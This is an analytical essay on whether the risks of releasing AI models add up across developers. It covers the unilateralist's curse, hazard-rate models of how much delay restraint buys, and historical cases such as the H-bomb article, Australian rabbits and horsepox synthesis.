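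### Releases that share their risk

The table assumes that the risks from each release are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a certain kind of model is good enough to make a disaster possible, and that if it is, the first release will lead to one. Each release on its own carries a 1% risk, as in the top row of the table. But five releases together also carry a 1% risk, not 4.9%, because either all five models are good enough or none is. So we can't tell whether the risks add up just from knowing that r is small.

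Some cases fall in between. If there is a 10% chance that the models are good enough, and each release then has a separate 10% chance of leading to disaster, one release again carries a 1% risk and five together carry a 4.1% risk.

The risks from different releases can also overlap because the same people would misuse them. If a gang needs only one suitable model to write malicious software, releasing four more that are equally good adds little risk, because the same gang would be making the same attempts.

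Some evidence suggests that models from different developers are similar enough to substitute for one another. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. If the test is a fair guide, someone who already had DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2 gained little additional help of this kind from gpt-oss-120b.

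*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as explanations. However, forecasting is very different from misuse, and the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

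Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns against reading too much into agreement between models. If two models are each right 60% of the time and their successes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions. But if 60% of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, both models may get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, and so match every time even if neither has influenced the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure of agreement, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

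Jo's point is a good argument against the claim that developers are producing copies of one another, but it matters less for assessing the risk of a release. If a second model fails on exactly the same tasks as the first, it gives a misuser nothing new, whether the models fail because they share training data or because the tasks are hard. It would be more useful to measure how often one model succeeds at a harmful task that another can't do.

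### What makes a later release add to the risk

A later release can add risk by reaching people who could not use earlier ones. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how withholding an AI model affects different groups. Sophisticated adversaries may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic misusers mostly lack these substitutes, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release, and there are more of them when access is cheap. If the first model released needs a data centre and the second runs on a laptop, the second may add a lot of risk even though it is no more capable.

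Commey assumes that a model's default safeguards deter casual misuse but that sophisticated users can remove them. If so, releasing a second model with equal abilities and no safeguards would add casual misusers but hardly any skilled ones.

Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, without shocks that reach several groups at once. But a rival's open-weight release can give every group a substitute on the same day, and the next release then adds much less risk than the model implies.

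A cheaper model can increase harm even if it attracts no new criminals. If it halves the cost of each fraud attempt, the same criminals can make twice as many attempts with the same money. A different model also gives another chance to people whose attempts failed, provided it doesn't fail at the same step.

A release most obviously adds to the risk when it brings new abilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a game between a laboratory, a defender and an adversary, calibrated to a series of successive AI models. It finds that welfare depends on the gap in capability between models, not on the level they have reached. This result is theoretical and doesn't come from observing real attackers, but it makes sense, since an attacker gains only the difference between the new model and what they already had. Commey adds that whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task.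 A model that is good enough for finding software vulnerabilities may be no use for carrying out an intrusion without human help.

A series of improving models can make risk look additive when it isn't. Suppose five developers release models in turn, capable of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 units of harm, and total harm equals that of the most dangerous model released. Each release raises the total by 20. But if the third developer had held back, the total would have stayed at 40 only until the fourth release, then risen to 80 and 100 as before. If each release had independently added 20 units, the total would have stayed 20 units lower permanently.

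### Between the sum and the extremes

When later releases overlap only partly with earlier ones, neither a plain sum nor a maximum fits. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a family of rules that runs from one extreme to the other. Leaving out the weights they allow for individual players, the formula is

X = (x₁ˢ + x₂ˢ + … + xₙˢ)¹ᐟˢ

When s is 1, this is the ordinary sum. As s grows without limit, it approaches the maximum, or best-shot, and as s becomes more and more negative, it approaches the minimum, or weakest-link. Economists call the rules with s above 1 "better-shot" and those with s below 1 "weaker-link". Under the better-shot rule with s equal to 2, two equally dangerous releases do about 1.4 times as much harm as one, and five do about 2.2 times as much.

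In the games Cornes and Hartley analyse, each player decides how much of their income to contribute to a public good. Under the weakest-link rule there is a range of equilibria, from no contributions up to the most that the least willing player wants. Under a weaker-link rule there is only one, given standard assumptions about preferences. For identical players, this single equilibrium generally doesn't approach the best one in the range as the rule approaches weakest-link. In one of their examples, with five players who value private spending and the public good equally, each ends up contributing a sixth of their income, when in the best equilibrium each would contribute half. A player who gives slightly more than the others raises the amount of the public good by only about a fifth of the extra, so it isn't worth doing alone.

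Better-shot games usually have several equilibria. For one common type of preferences, Cornes and Hartley show that once s is large enough, these equilibria are the same as in the best-shot game, apart from ties. One player contributes and everyone else free-rides, so people may behave as if only the best contribution counted even when others would still add a little.

These results assume that players can adjust their contributions gradually. If developers must either release or abstain, an intermediate rule can also produce two equilibria. When harm follows the rule with s at 2, and five releases together do 10 units of harm to each developer, the first release adds 4.5 units and the fifth adds 1.1. With g at 3, a developer holds back if nobody else releases and releases if everybody else does.

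In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules to computer systems that depend on the work of many programmers and administrators. He calls the sum rule "total effort".

Varian shows that adding people with varying costs of effort makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. Under total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work, and a larger group is likely to include somebody better suited to it. Under weakest link, everyone matches the effort of the person who finds it most costly, and that person's costs are likely to be higher in a larger group.

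Adding people tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, and adding developers likewise raises the risk when one release does all the harm. A total-effort system tends to become more reliable as people join, because a hard-working programmer can make up for a lazy colleague. Developers can't make up for each other in this way, even when harms add up, because each can withhold only its own model. If another developer acquires a dangerous model, withholding it only keeps the risk from rising.

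## Many possible releasers and the most optimistic judgement

In the release game and the additive game, developers know what they would lose from a release and publish because they would gain more. But someone may still release a dangerous technology even when every actor wants only what is best for everyone. If they disagree about whether release would do more good than harm, the most optimistic one publishes while the rest hold back.

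Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) name the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help people build defences as well as weapons. Most think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

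The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions. If several bidders estimate what an item is worth and the highest estimate wins, the winner has probably paid too much, even if the bidders are right on average. Similarly, the most favourable estimate of a release tends to be too favourable, and the error grows with the number of people making estimates.

### The chance that somebody misjudges

Let V be the true value of a release to everybody, counting benefits as well as harms, so that V is negative for a technology that ought to stay private. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error d, which is independent of everyone else's error, and releases if its estimate V + d is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, an actor wrongly releases if d is larger than −V, which has probability

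p = 1 − F(−V)

Each actor gets it right with probability F(−V), so all N get it right with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them releases is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the net harm is about as large as a typical error. Then F(1) is 0.84, so p is about 0.16. One actor alone would probably make the right decision, but with four actors there is about a 50% chance that at least one will release.

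One actor could decide never to release, whatever its own estimate. This changes the outcome only if that actor would otherwise have released and no other actor would, so it lowers P by p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. This is the effect of restraint in the threshold model, multiplied by p because the actor might have held back anyway.

| Number of actors | Chance that somebody releases | Reduction if one actor never releases |
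|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16 points |
| 2 | 29% | 13 points |
| 4 | 50% | 9 points |
| 5 | 58% | 8 points |
| 20 | 97% | 0.6 points |

These reductions are small partly because the abstainer would usually have held back anyway. When it would otherwise have released the technology, holding back prevents the release half the time in a group of five, but only 4% of the time in a group of twenty.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, since overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that P approaches 1 as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the release is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. A larger group is less likely to miss a beneficial release, because every actor would have to wrongly hold back. If V is +1, all five actors do so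 about once in 10,000 times.

### Conditioning on being decisive

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the excess releases that the unilateralist's curse would otherwise produce. One way to do this requires no communication. An actor's decision to release matters only if nobody else is going to release, which means everyone else has judged against it. The actor should therefore assess what the release is worth on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest in the group. Careful bidders at auctions make the equivalent adjustment when they bid less than their own estimate.

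Suppose that before anyone looks at the evidence, V is equally likely to be positive or negative and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then gets an estimate with the same kind of error as before. An actor on its own should halve its estimate, because the evidence is no more reliable than the starting assumption. An estimate of 0.54 therefore gives an expected value of 0.27, which is a reason to release. But if a second actor releases whenever its own estimate is above 0.54, the first actor's choice matters only when the second actor's estimate is below that, and taking this into account brings the expected value down to zero. The estimate therefore has to be above 0.54 to justify release with two actors, and above 1 with four. The 2013 and 2016 versions of the paper give the same two figures.

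If all four actors use a bar of 1, the chance that they release a technology worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. If only one of them uses it, the chance falls to 42%. A group of twenty needs a higher bar, but even a bar of 1 would cut its chance from 97% to 37%, while one permanent abstainer would cut it by only 0.6 points. Little benefit is lost when everyone is this cautious. Four actors with a bar of 1 still have a 94% chance of releasing a technology worth +1, because only one of them has to clear the bar.

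Trust is also less of a problem here than in the release game. Bostrom and colleagues explain in a note that because all the actors want the same thing, the best rule for everyone to follow is also an equilibrium. No single actor can improve the expected outcome by departing from it.

The same note describes a case in which the best rule involves chance. Each actor sees a green or red light signalling whether to release, and a green light is right only 75% of the time. If good and bad releases are equally likely and equally important, five actors who always act on green will carry out 76% of the bad releases. They would do best if each acted on green only about 43% of the time, which would reduce the bad releases carried out to 43% while still carrying out 86% of the good ones.

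Actors can rarely be this precise in practice. They need to know roughly how many others could release, how reliable the others' judgement is, and whether the others are making the same adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the calculation will often be infeasible for people, who also seldom can express the value of a release as a single number. The direction of the adjustment is much easier to get right than its size.

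### Deciding as a group

Actors who can talk to one another could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding whether to release. If they pool their estimates, independent errors largely cancel out. But they may not know who the others are, and telling them about a dangerous discovery may itself be the release. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but he could hardly have asked their opinion without telling them what he had found. At first he vowed to tell nobody, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors describe this as unilaterally triggering the British bomb project.

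People can also share everything they know and still disagree. The remaining option is for each actor to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, or as the paper puts it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the number of people who could make the mistake falls to one. A majority vote is better because a single optimist can't determine the result. These are the chances of release for five actors under the various procedures, with the same errors as before:

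| Procedure | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One never releases, the others act on their own estimates | 50% | 99.9% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the best bar for five, about 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

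The last row shows the reverse of the curse. When everyone has a veto, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic judgement, and the group misses more than half of the releases worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the vetoes of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

When no vote is possible, an actor can imagine a vote and release the technology only if it thinks most of the others would approve. It can also defer to existing laws and customs, provided they discourage acting alone. Scientists have sometimes created such a custom themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

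When a group votes on whether to release something, it is hard to decide who should get a vote. If three laboratories could publish something dangerous and two want to, a vote among the three excludes the millions who would bear the risk. But outsiders can't easily judge a secret discovery, because explaining it to them would release it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew what the experts know. They also doubt whether a group should give a vote to a member who intends to go ahead regardless of the result.

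### The hydrogen bomb article

Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, people believed that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an account by the freelance writer Howard Morland. The editors thought nuclear secrecy prevented proper public debate. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources.

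The government went to court to stop them, and Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction on 26 March. He reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. The Press Connection, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed that letter in full on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* published Morland's article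 in November.

Release of the secret was best-shot, because once a single newspaper had printed the letter, suppressing the magazine's article served no purpose. The harm depends on more than release, since a country that wants a hydrogen bomb needs materials and industry as well as an explanation. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the decision to publish was wrong.

The model's assumption of independent judgements fails badly here. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account from 1979, mentions nuclear "hobbyists" who were determined to prove that the government's secret was not secret. They were reacting to the attempt to suppress the article, so forcing one actor to hold back made others more likely to release. N was also not four. If a secret can be pieced together from published sources, anyone with enough patience is a possible releaser, and there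 may be no way to count them. The assumption that everyone acts for the common good is doubtful too, at least for the four governments, which had obvious military reasons to keep quiet.

### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues regard the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a clearer mistake. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. In their account, this looks like a simple threshold case, in which the first person to release rabbits causes all the damage.

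*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 90 importations to the mainland before Austin's, beginning with five domestic rabbits that arrived in Sydney in 1788. Records describe at least 30% of these as releases into the wild. Some of the rabbits established local populations, but none spread across the country. Austin's 24 rabbits, partly of wild ancestry, reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Within three years they numbered in the thousands. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest colonization on record for an introduced mammal.

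Alves and colleagues compared DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Fifty-seven of the 62 belonged to one genetic group that covered thousands of kilometres, and its closest British relatives lived in the part of England where Austin's family had caught his wild rabbits. If changes to the land had been the only trigger, several of the old populations should have spread at about the same time. Farming may still have made the land easier to invade. An earlier genetic study had argued for several separate origins, but Alves and colleagues point out that it did not sample the European and domestic populations the rabbits came from.

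So release was best-shot in the sense that the damage depended on the most invasive rabbits anyone released, not on whether anyone released rabbits. After 70 years, someone counting releases might have concluded that releasing rabbits was harmless, when nobody had yet released the dangerous kind.

That also makes Austin a poor example of the curse. In the model, the releaser is an unusual optimist whom most others would have outvoted, but so many people were importing rabbits that settlers in 1859 might well have voted Austin's way. Their errors were not independent, because they all drew on the same misleading experience. Austin also wanted something to hunt on his estate, so he wasn't acting purely for the common good. Even so, it might have mattered a great deal if he had held back. One of his relatives recalled that it was difficult to find even six wild rabbits to send, and Alves and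 colleagues know of no other record that explicitly describes a release of wild rabbits on the mainland. But New Zealand has a record of one in 1858, so somebody else might eventually have made the same mistake.

### The synthesis of horsepox

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. In 2016 the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce synthesized it in Canada, with funding from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. Critics worried that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagines one scientist out of 100 deciding to pursue research that ought to be left alone. Even if each has only a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

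The choice arose again over publication. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. An author needs only one journal to accept a paper, so acceptance is best-shot, and a careful journal may only delay publication. These two journals, though, may have rejected the paper for reasons other than security. The experiment was already public before the paper appeared, since Evans had discussed it at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016 and the company had issued a press release in March 2017. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) calls the episode an information hazard, a case in which true information might help someone cause harm, and blames media coverage for spreading the implications further.

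Whether one publication is enough to cause the harm is uncertain. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall conclude in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments will remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people. If they are right, the threshold model with one release doesn't fit, and later work could add to the risk by making the techniques more familiar. Tonix did such work and announced in January 2020 that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) remarks in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Critics who object only to the first release are treating the risk as a threshold, but it may be closer to additive or independent-chance.

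The two projects were not independent judgements either, since the same company was behind both. It had a commercial interest, so it may not have been acting only for the common good. Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* finds the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. A firm that overestimates its own profits can cause the same damage as an altruist who overestimates the public benefit. But asking the firm to defer to others' judgement will work only if it cares about more than profit.

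Better information might have prevented the horsepox synthesis. Tonix's Seth Lederman said he would not have been interested in synthesizing the virus if he had known a natural sample was available. KPBS (2018) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control had one, and that Evans had tracked it down in 2014. This is good evidence for sharing facts before deciding, though it relies on Lederman's account after the fact.

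### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues, who argue for the principle of conformity, admit that history does not clearly show that people would have been better off following it. Many advances came from people who defied almost everyone around them. The 2013 version of their paper discusses Galileo, who on a simple reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church, and calls this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". The published version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate, including the public, might have supported him.

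They also suggest that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, or that the curse used to help balance other strong pressures towards conformity. In the 2013 version they add that humanity may just have been lucky. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing the curse could make things worse wherever that conformity survives.

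*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people who want to act alone still face peer pressure, loyalty to their group, punishment for dissent and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. In the model, such pressures can make it harmful to adopt a higher bar for release. Suppose four actors are so timid that they underestimate the value of every release by 1. They then behave as if they had already adopted the right bar, and they release a technology worth +1 with a probability of 94%. If somebody persuades them to adopt a bar of 1 as well, that probability falls to 50%.

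But the essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says that people widely understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This exception covers much of what matters for dangerous releases. Its claim that people widely understand the dangers also seems too strong, given that Australians lived with rabbits for 70 years without realizing what the wrong kind could do.

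Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, even though many others are screening molecules too, because later stages are there to catch dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future artificial intelligence as all three. This seems right, and it suggests that checks have to come before a release, because nobody can recall a published design, whereas a drug trial can stop after a bad result.

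Correlated errors reduce the risk from having many actors, but they also weaken the remedies. If everyone makes the same error, a group of any size is no more likely to release than a single actor. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that five of them release a technology worth −1 is 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. For twenty actors, it is 65% instead of 97%. But shared errors don't cancel out when the actors pool their estimates. With the same correlation, a group of five that acts on its average estimate makes a bad release 10% of the time instead of 1%. A comment on the LessWrong essay points out that if 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, a majority reflects only one person's opinion. The comment also warns that pressure to conform can destroy the independent thinking that makes a group's judgement worth following,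 and recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it. If one actor can publish a dangerous discovery together with a tested defence and the others can't, their decision to hold back is weak evidence about whether that actor should. Another example comes from Armstrong's discussion of technology companies. A very large company can bring a harmful but popular product to so many people at once that regulators are unlikely to remove it afterwards, whereas they could more easily deal with a small company's version. For something anyone can copy, this difference shrinks as copies spread, because people who get the file from somebody else may not know or care who published it first. An actor that thinks its own release would be safer than a rival's therefore needs a reason that still applies once others have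 the technology.

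## How much time restraint buys, and for whom

In the threshold model so far, q is the chance that a rival releases, but the model doesn't specify a period. The period matters because a rival that will almost certainly publish within ten years may be very unlikely to publish this month. Adding time to the model also lets it include delay, since a developer that can't prevent a release may still postpone it through restraint.

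### Adding up the rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose five developers each have a constant hazard rate of 0.4 a year for releasing a technology, independent of the others. On any given day, each has about a 0.1% chance of releasing, and two releases on the same day are unlikely enough to ignore. The chance that somebody releases that day is therefore about five times the chance for one developer, so the rates add up to 2 a year for the first release. With a constant rate, the average wait is one divided by the rate, which is 6 months here. If one developer abstains, the rate falls to 1.6 a year and the average wait rises to 7.5 months.

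So even when one release does all the harm, part of the risk is additive. Each developer contributes its own 0.4 to the rate at which the first release arrives. How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks. With a total rate of 2, the chance of a release within t years is 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, which gives these figures:

| Period | Chance of a release, all five free to publish | Chance if one abstains | Reduction |
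|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2.9 points |
| 6 months | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| 1 year | 86% | 80% | 7 points |
| 5 years | 99.995% | 99.97% | 0.03 points |

Over one month, a single developer has a 3.3% chance of releasing, and abstaining lowers the total risk by 2.9 percentage points, so the risk is close to additive. Over five years, the developer's own chance of releasing is 86%, but abstaining lowers the total risk by almost nothing. People who disagree about whether a developer's restraint matters may have different periods in mind.

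The average gain of 1.5 months comes entirely from the one case in five in which the abstainer would have been first, and the others take another 7.5 months on average. In the remaining four cases, another developer would have been first anyway, so abstaining gains no time.

Each further abstention delays the release by more than the one before. As developers drop out one by one, the average wait rises from 6 months to 7.5, 10, 15 and 30, and when the last one drops out the release never happens. With twenty developers, each at the same individual rate as before, a single abstention adds about two days to the average wait. If the rates are unequal, with one developer at 1.6 and the other four at 0.1 each, the fast developer adds two years by abstaining, while a slow one adds about ten days.

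### The race with a defence

If nothing changes during a delay, the same harm happens later. Delay reduces the harm if people use the time to prepare, for example by developing a vaccine or repairing vulnerable software. Suppose a defence that would make the release harmless arrives at a rate of 1 a year, independently of the developers. Its chance of coming first is its share of all the rates added together:

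1 / (1 + 2) = 33% if all five may release, and 1 / (1 + 1.6) = 38% if one abstains

Restraint by one developer raises the chance that the defence is ready in time by 5 percentage points. That chance rises from 14% to 20% if the defence instead takes exactly a year, and from 61% to 67% if it takes exactly three months.

These figures assume that defenders work at the same speed however much time they have. If they relax when one developer holds back, and their rate drops from 1 to 0.8, the chance that the defence comes first falls back to 33%, the same as without the restraint.

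Economists studied this problem in computer security long before it came up with AI models. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later, to give the vendor time to write a patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who sets the length of this protected period and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society, so the planner does better by shortening the period to hurry the vendor along. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround before a patch exists, the planner can shorten the period further. But workarounds can also raise the total cost to society, because the users who have them make things worse for the users who don't.

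The usual protected period today is 90 days. Google's security team Project Zero kept that deadline in 2025 but began a trial of also publicly naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains that a patch often has to pass from one vendor to another before it reaches users, who remain exposed until they install it. The announcement starts that process earlier.

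A researcher who sets such a deadline controls when the flaw becomes public, at least until somebody else finds it. A developer that withholds a model can't promise defenders 90 days, because it controls only its own share of the total rate and any of its four rivals may publish tomorrow.

### When the order is known

The calculation with rates suits a developer that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals. Now suppose everybody knows that the five developers will be ready to release after 3, 7, 9, 14 and 20 months, and that each will release as soon as it can. If the first developer holds back, the first release comes after 7 months instead of 3, a delay of 4 months, which is its lead over the second developer. If any of the other four holds back alone, the first release still comes after 3 months.

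If the first two developers both abstain, they postpone the release by 6 months, to month 9, and the second developer accounts for 2 of those months. The fifth developer can delay the release only if all four ahead of it also abstain.

AI developers usually know roughly how far ahead or behind they are, partly because researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. A developer that knows it is a year ahead can delay a technology's arrival by a year through restraint, far more than the average for its field would suggest. One that knows it is behind can't claim the average delay as the value of its own restraint.

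### When releases share a cause

Rates add up only if the releases are independent. But developers buy similar chips and read the same papers, so a fall in the price of computing or a newly published training method can make several of them ready to release at the same time.

Adding the developers' rates can be very misleading, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a release becomes possible only after a fall in computing costs, which arrives at a rate of 0.4 a year, and all five developers then publish on the same day. Each developer's own rate is still 0.4, so adding the rates would suggest an average wait of 6 months. The true average is 30 months, and one developer's restraint would not delay the first release, because the other four would still publish that day.

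In a milder case, 0.3 of each developer's rate comes from the shared event and 0.1 from its own efforts. The total rate is then 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. If one developer abstains, the total falls by an eighth instead of a fifth, and the chance that the defence comes first rises by 3 percentage points instead of 5.

Cheaper computing can also gradually raise every developer's release rate. If each rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, and one of five developers abstains, the average wait grows by 12%, compared with 25% when rates are constant. The delay is smaller because releases cluster more closely in time, so the next developer follows sooner.

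Software flaws provide a real example of bunching. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a vulnerability known as Dirty Frag and agreed to keep it quiet for five days while the makers of different versions of Linux prepared patches. The Decoder reports that other people independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any patch was ready, so Kim's restraint delayed disclosure by a few hours instead of the agreed five days. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw. The other finders were independent in that they hadn't copied Kim, but discoveries so close together suggest that something had prompted several people to look in the same place.

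### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Delaying a release holds up everyone waiting for the technology, including people who would have used it for protection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether criminals or the people defending against them gain more when researchers publish something that could be misused.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It therefore helps most those who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. Code matters most to less capable attackers, since capable ones could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who couldn't afford to train the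 model.

For defenders, it also matters whether a good solution exists and how easily it spreads. In software, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Defenders in other fields have much worse options. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

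Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognize each other, and a software patch can't change that habit. Software that detects AI-generated material is of limited help because attackers can use it too. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and does so more often than in computer security.

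They wrote this when the main worry was fake text and speech. Current models also find software flaws, and software security is the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication helped defenders most. They reasoned that patches are quick to make and install, so their conclusion applies to these models only if defenders can patch flaws as fast as models find them.

They also exclude from the decision the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same research. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". The rates above measure only how much difference one developer's choice makes while the others carry on as before.

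### Different delays for different people

Commey compares attackers and defenders by how long each takes to find an adequate substitute for a model that a laboratory restricts. Sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of λ a year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of δ. Each group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route open to it. For example, an intelligence service might have a rate of 0.3 for stealing the weights, 0.25 for training a copy on the hosted model's answers and 0.4 for waiting until a foreign company publishes something similar, for a total of 0.95. A small water company can't steal or copy models, so it may have only the last route.

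Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access when λ, the rate at which they find substitutes, is greater than δ, the rate for defenders. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 and δ is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. With later years discounted at a rate ρ of 0.35, adversaries have the capability for λ/(λ + ρ), or 73%, of the discounted future, and defenders have it for δ/(δ + ρ), or 67%. Someone who justifies restriction as a head start for defenders is assuming that δ is greater than λ.

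This condition alone doesn't settle whether release is better. A release gives the model to adversaries and defenders at once, and what each group gains by a later date depends on how useful the model is to it and how likely it is that it would otherwise still lack a substitute. With Commey's baseline values, a release adds nearly equal capability to the two groups after one year (0.43 units for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders). In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, and release adds slightly more capability to adversaries.

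Commey assumes that the two groups find their substitutes independently. Suppose instead that each group's baseline rate includes 0.4 from the same foreign release. Adversaries then get a substitute first in 44% of cases instead of 58%, defenders get one first in 24% instead of 42%, and both groups get one on the same day in the remaining 32%. Adversaries still have the advantage, but only because of routes that defenders can't use, such as theft.

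### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also let selected defenders use a model before anyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* finds that if attackers and defenders receive the model together, defenders can end up working just to keep pace, whereas early access for defenders alone gives them a protective lead. The best length for the head start balances this gain against what everyone else loses by waiting.

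Commey adds that the head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If they do so at a rate of μ and the period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

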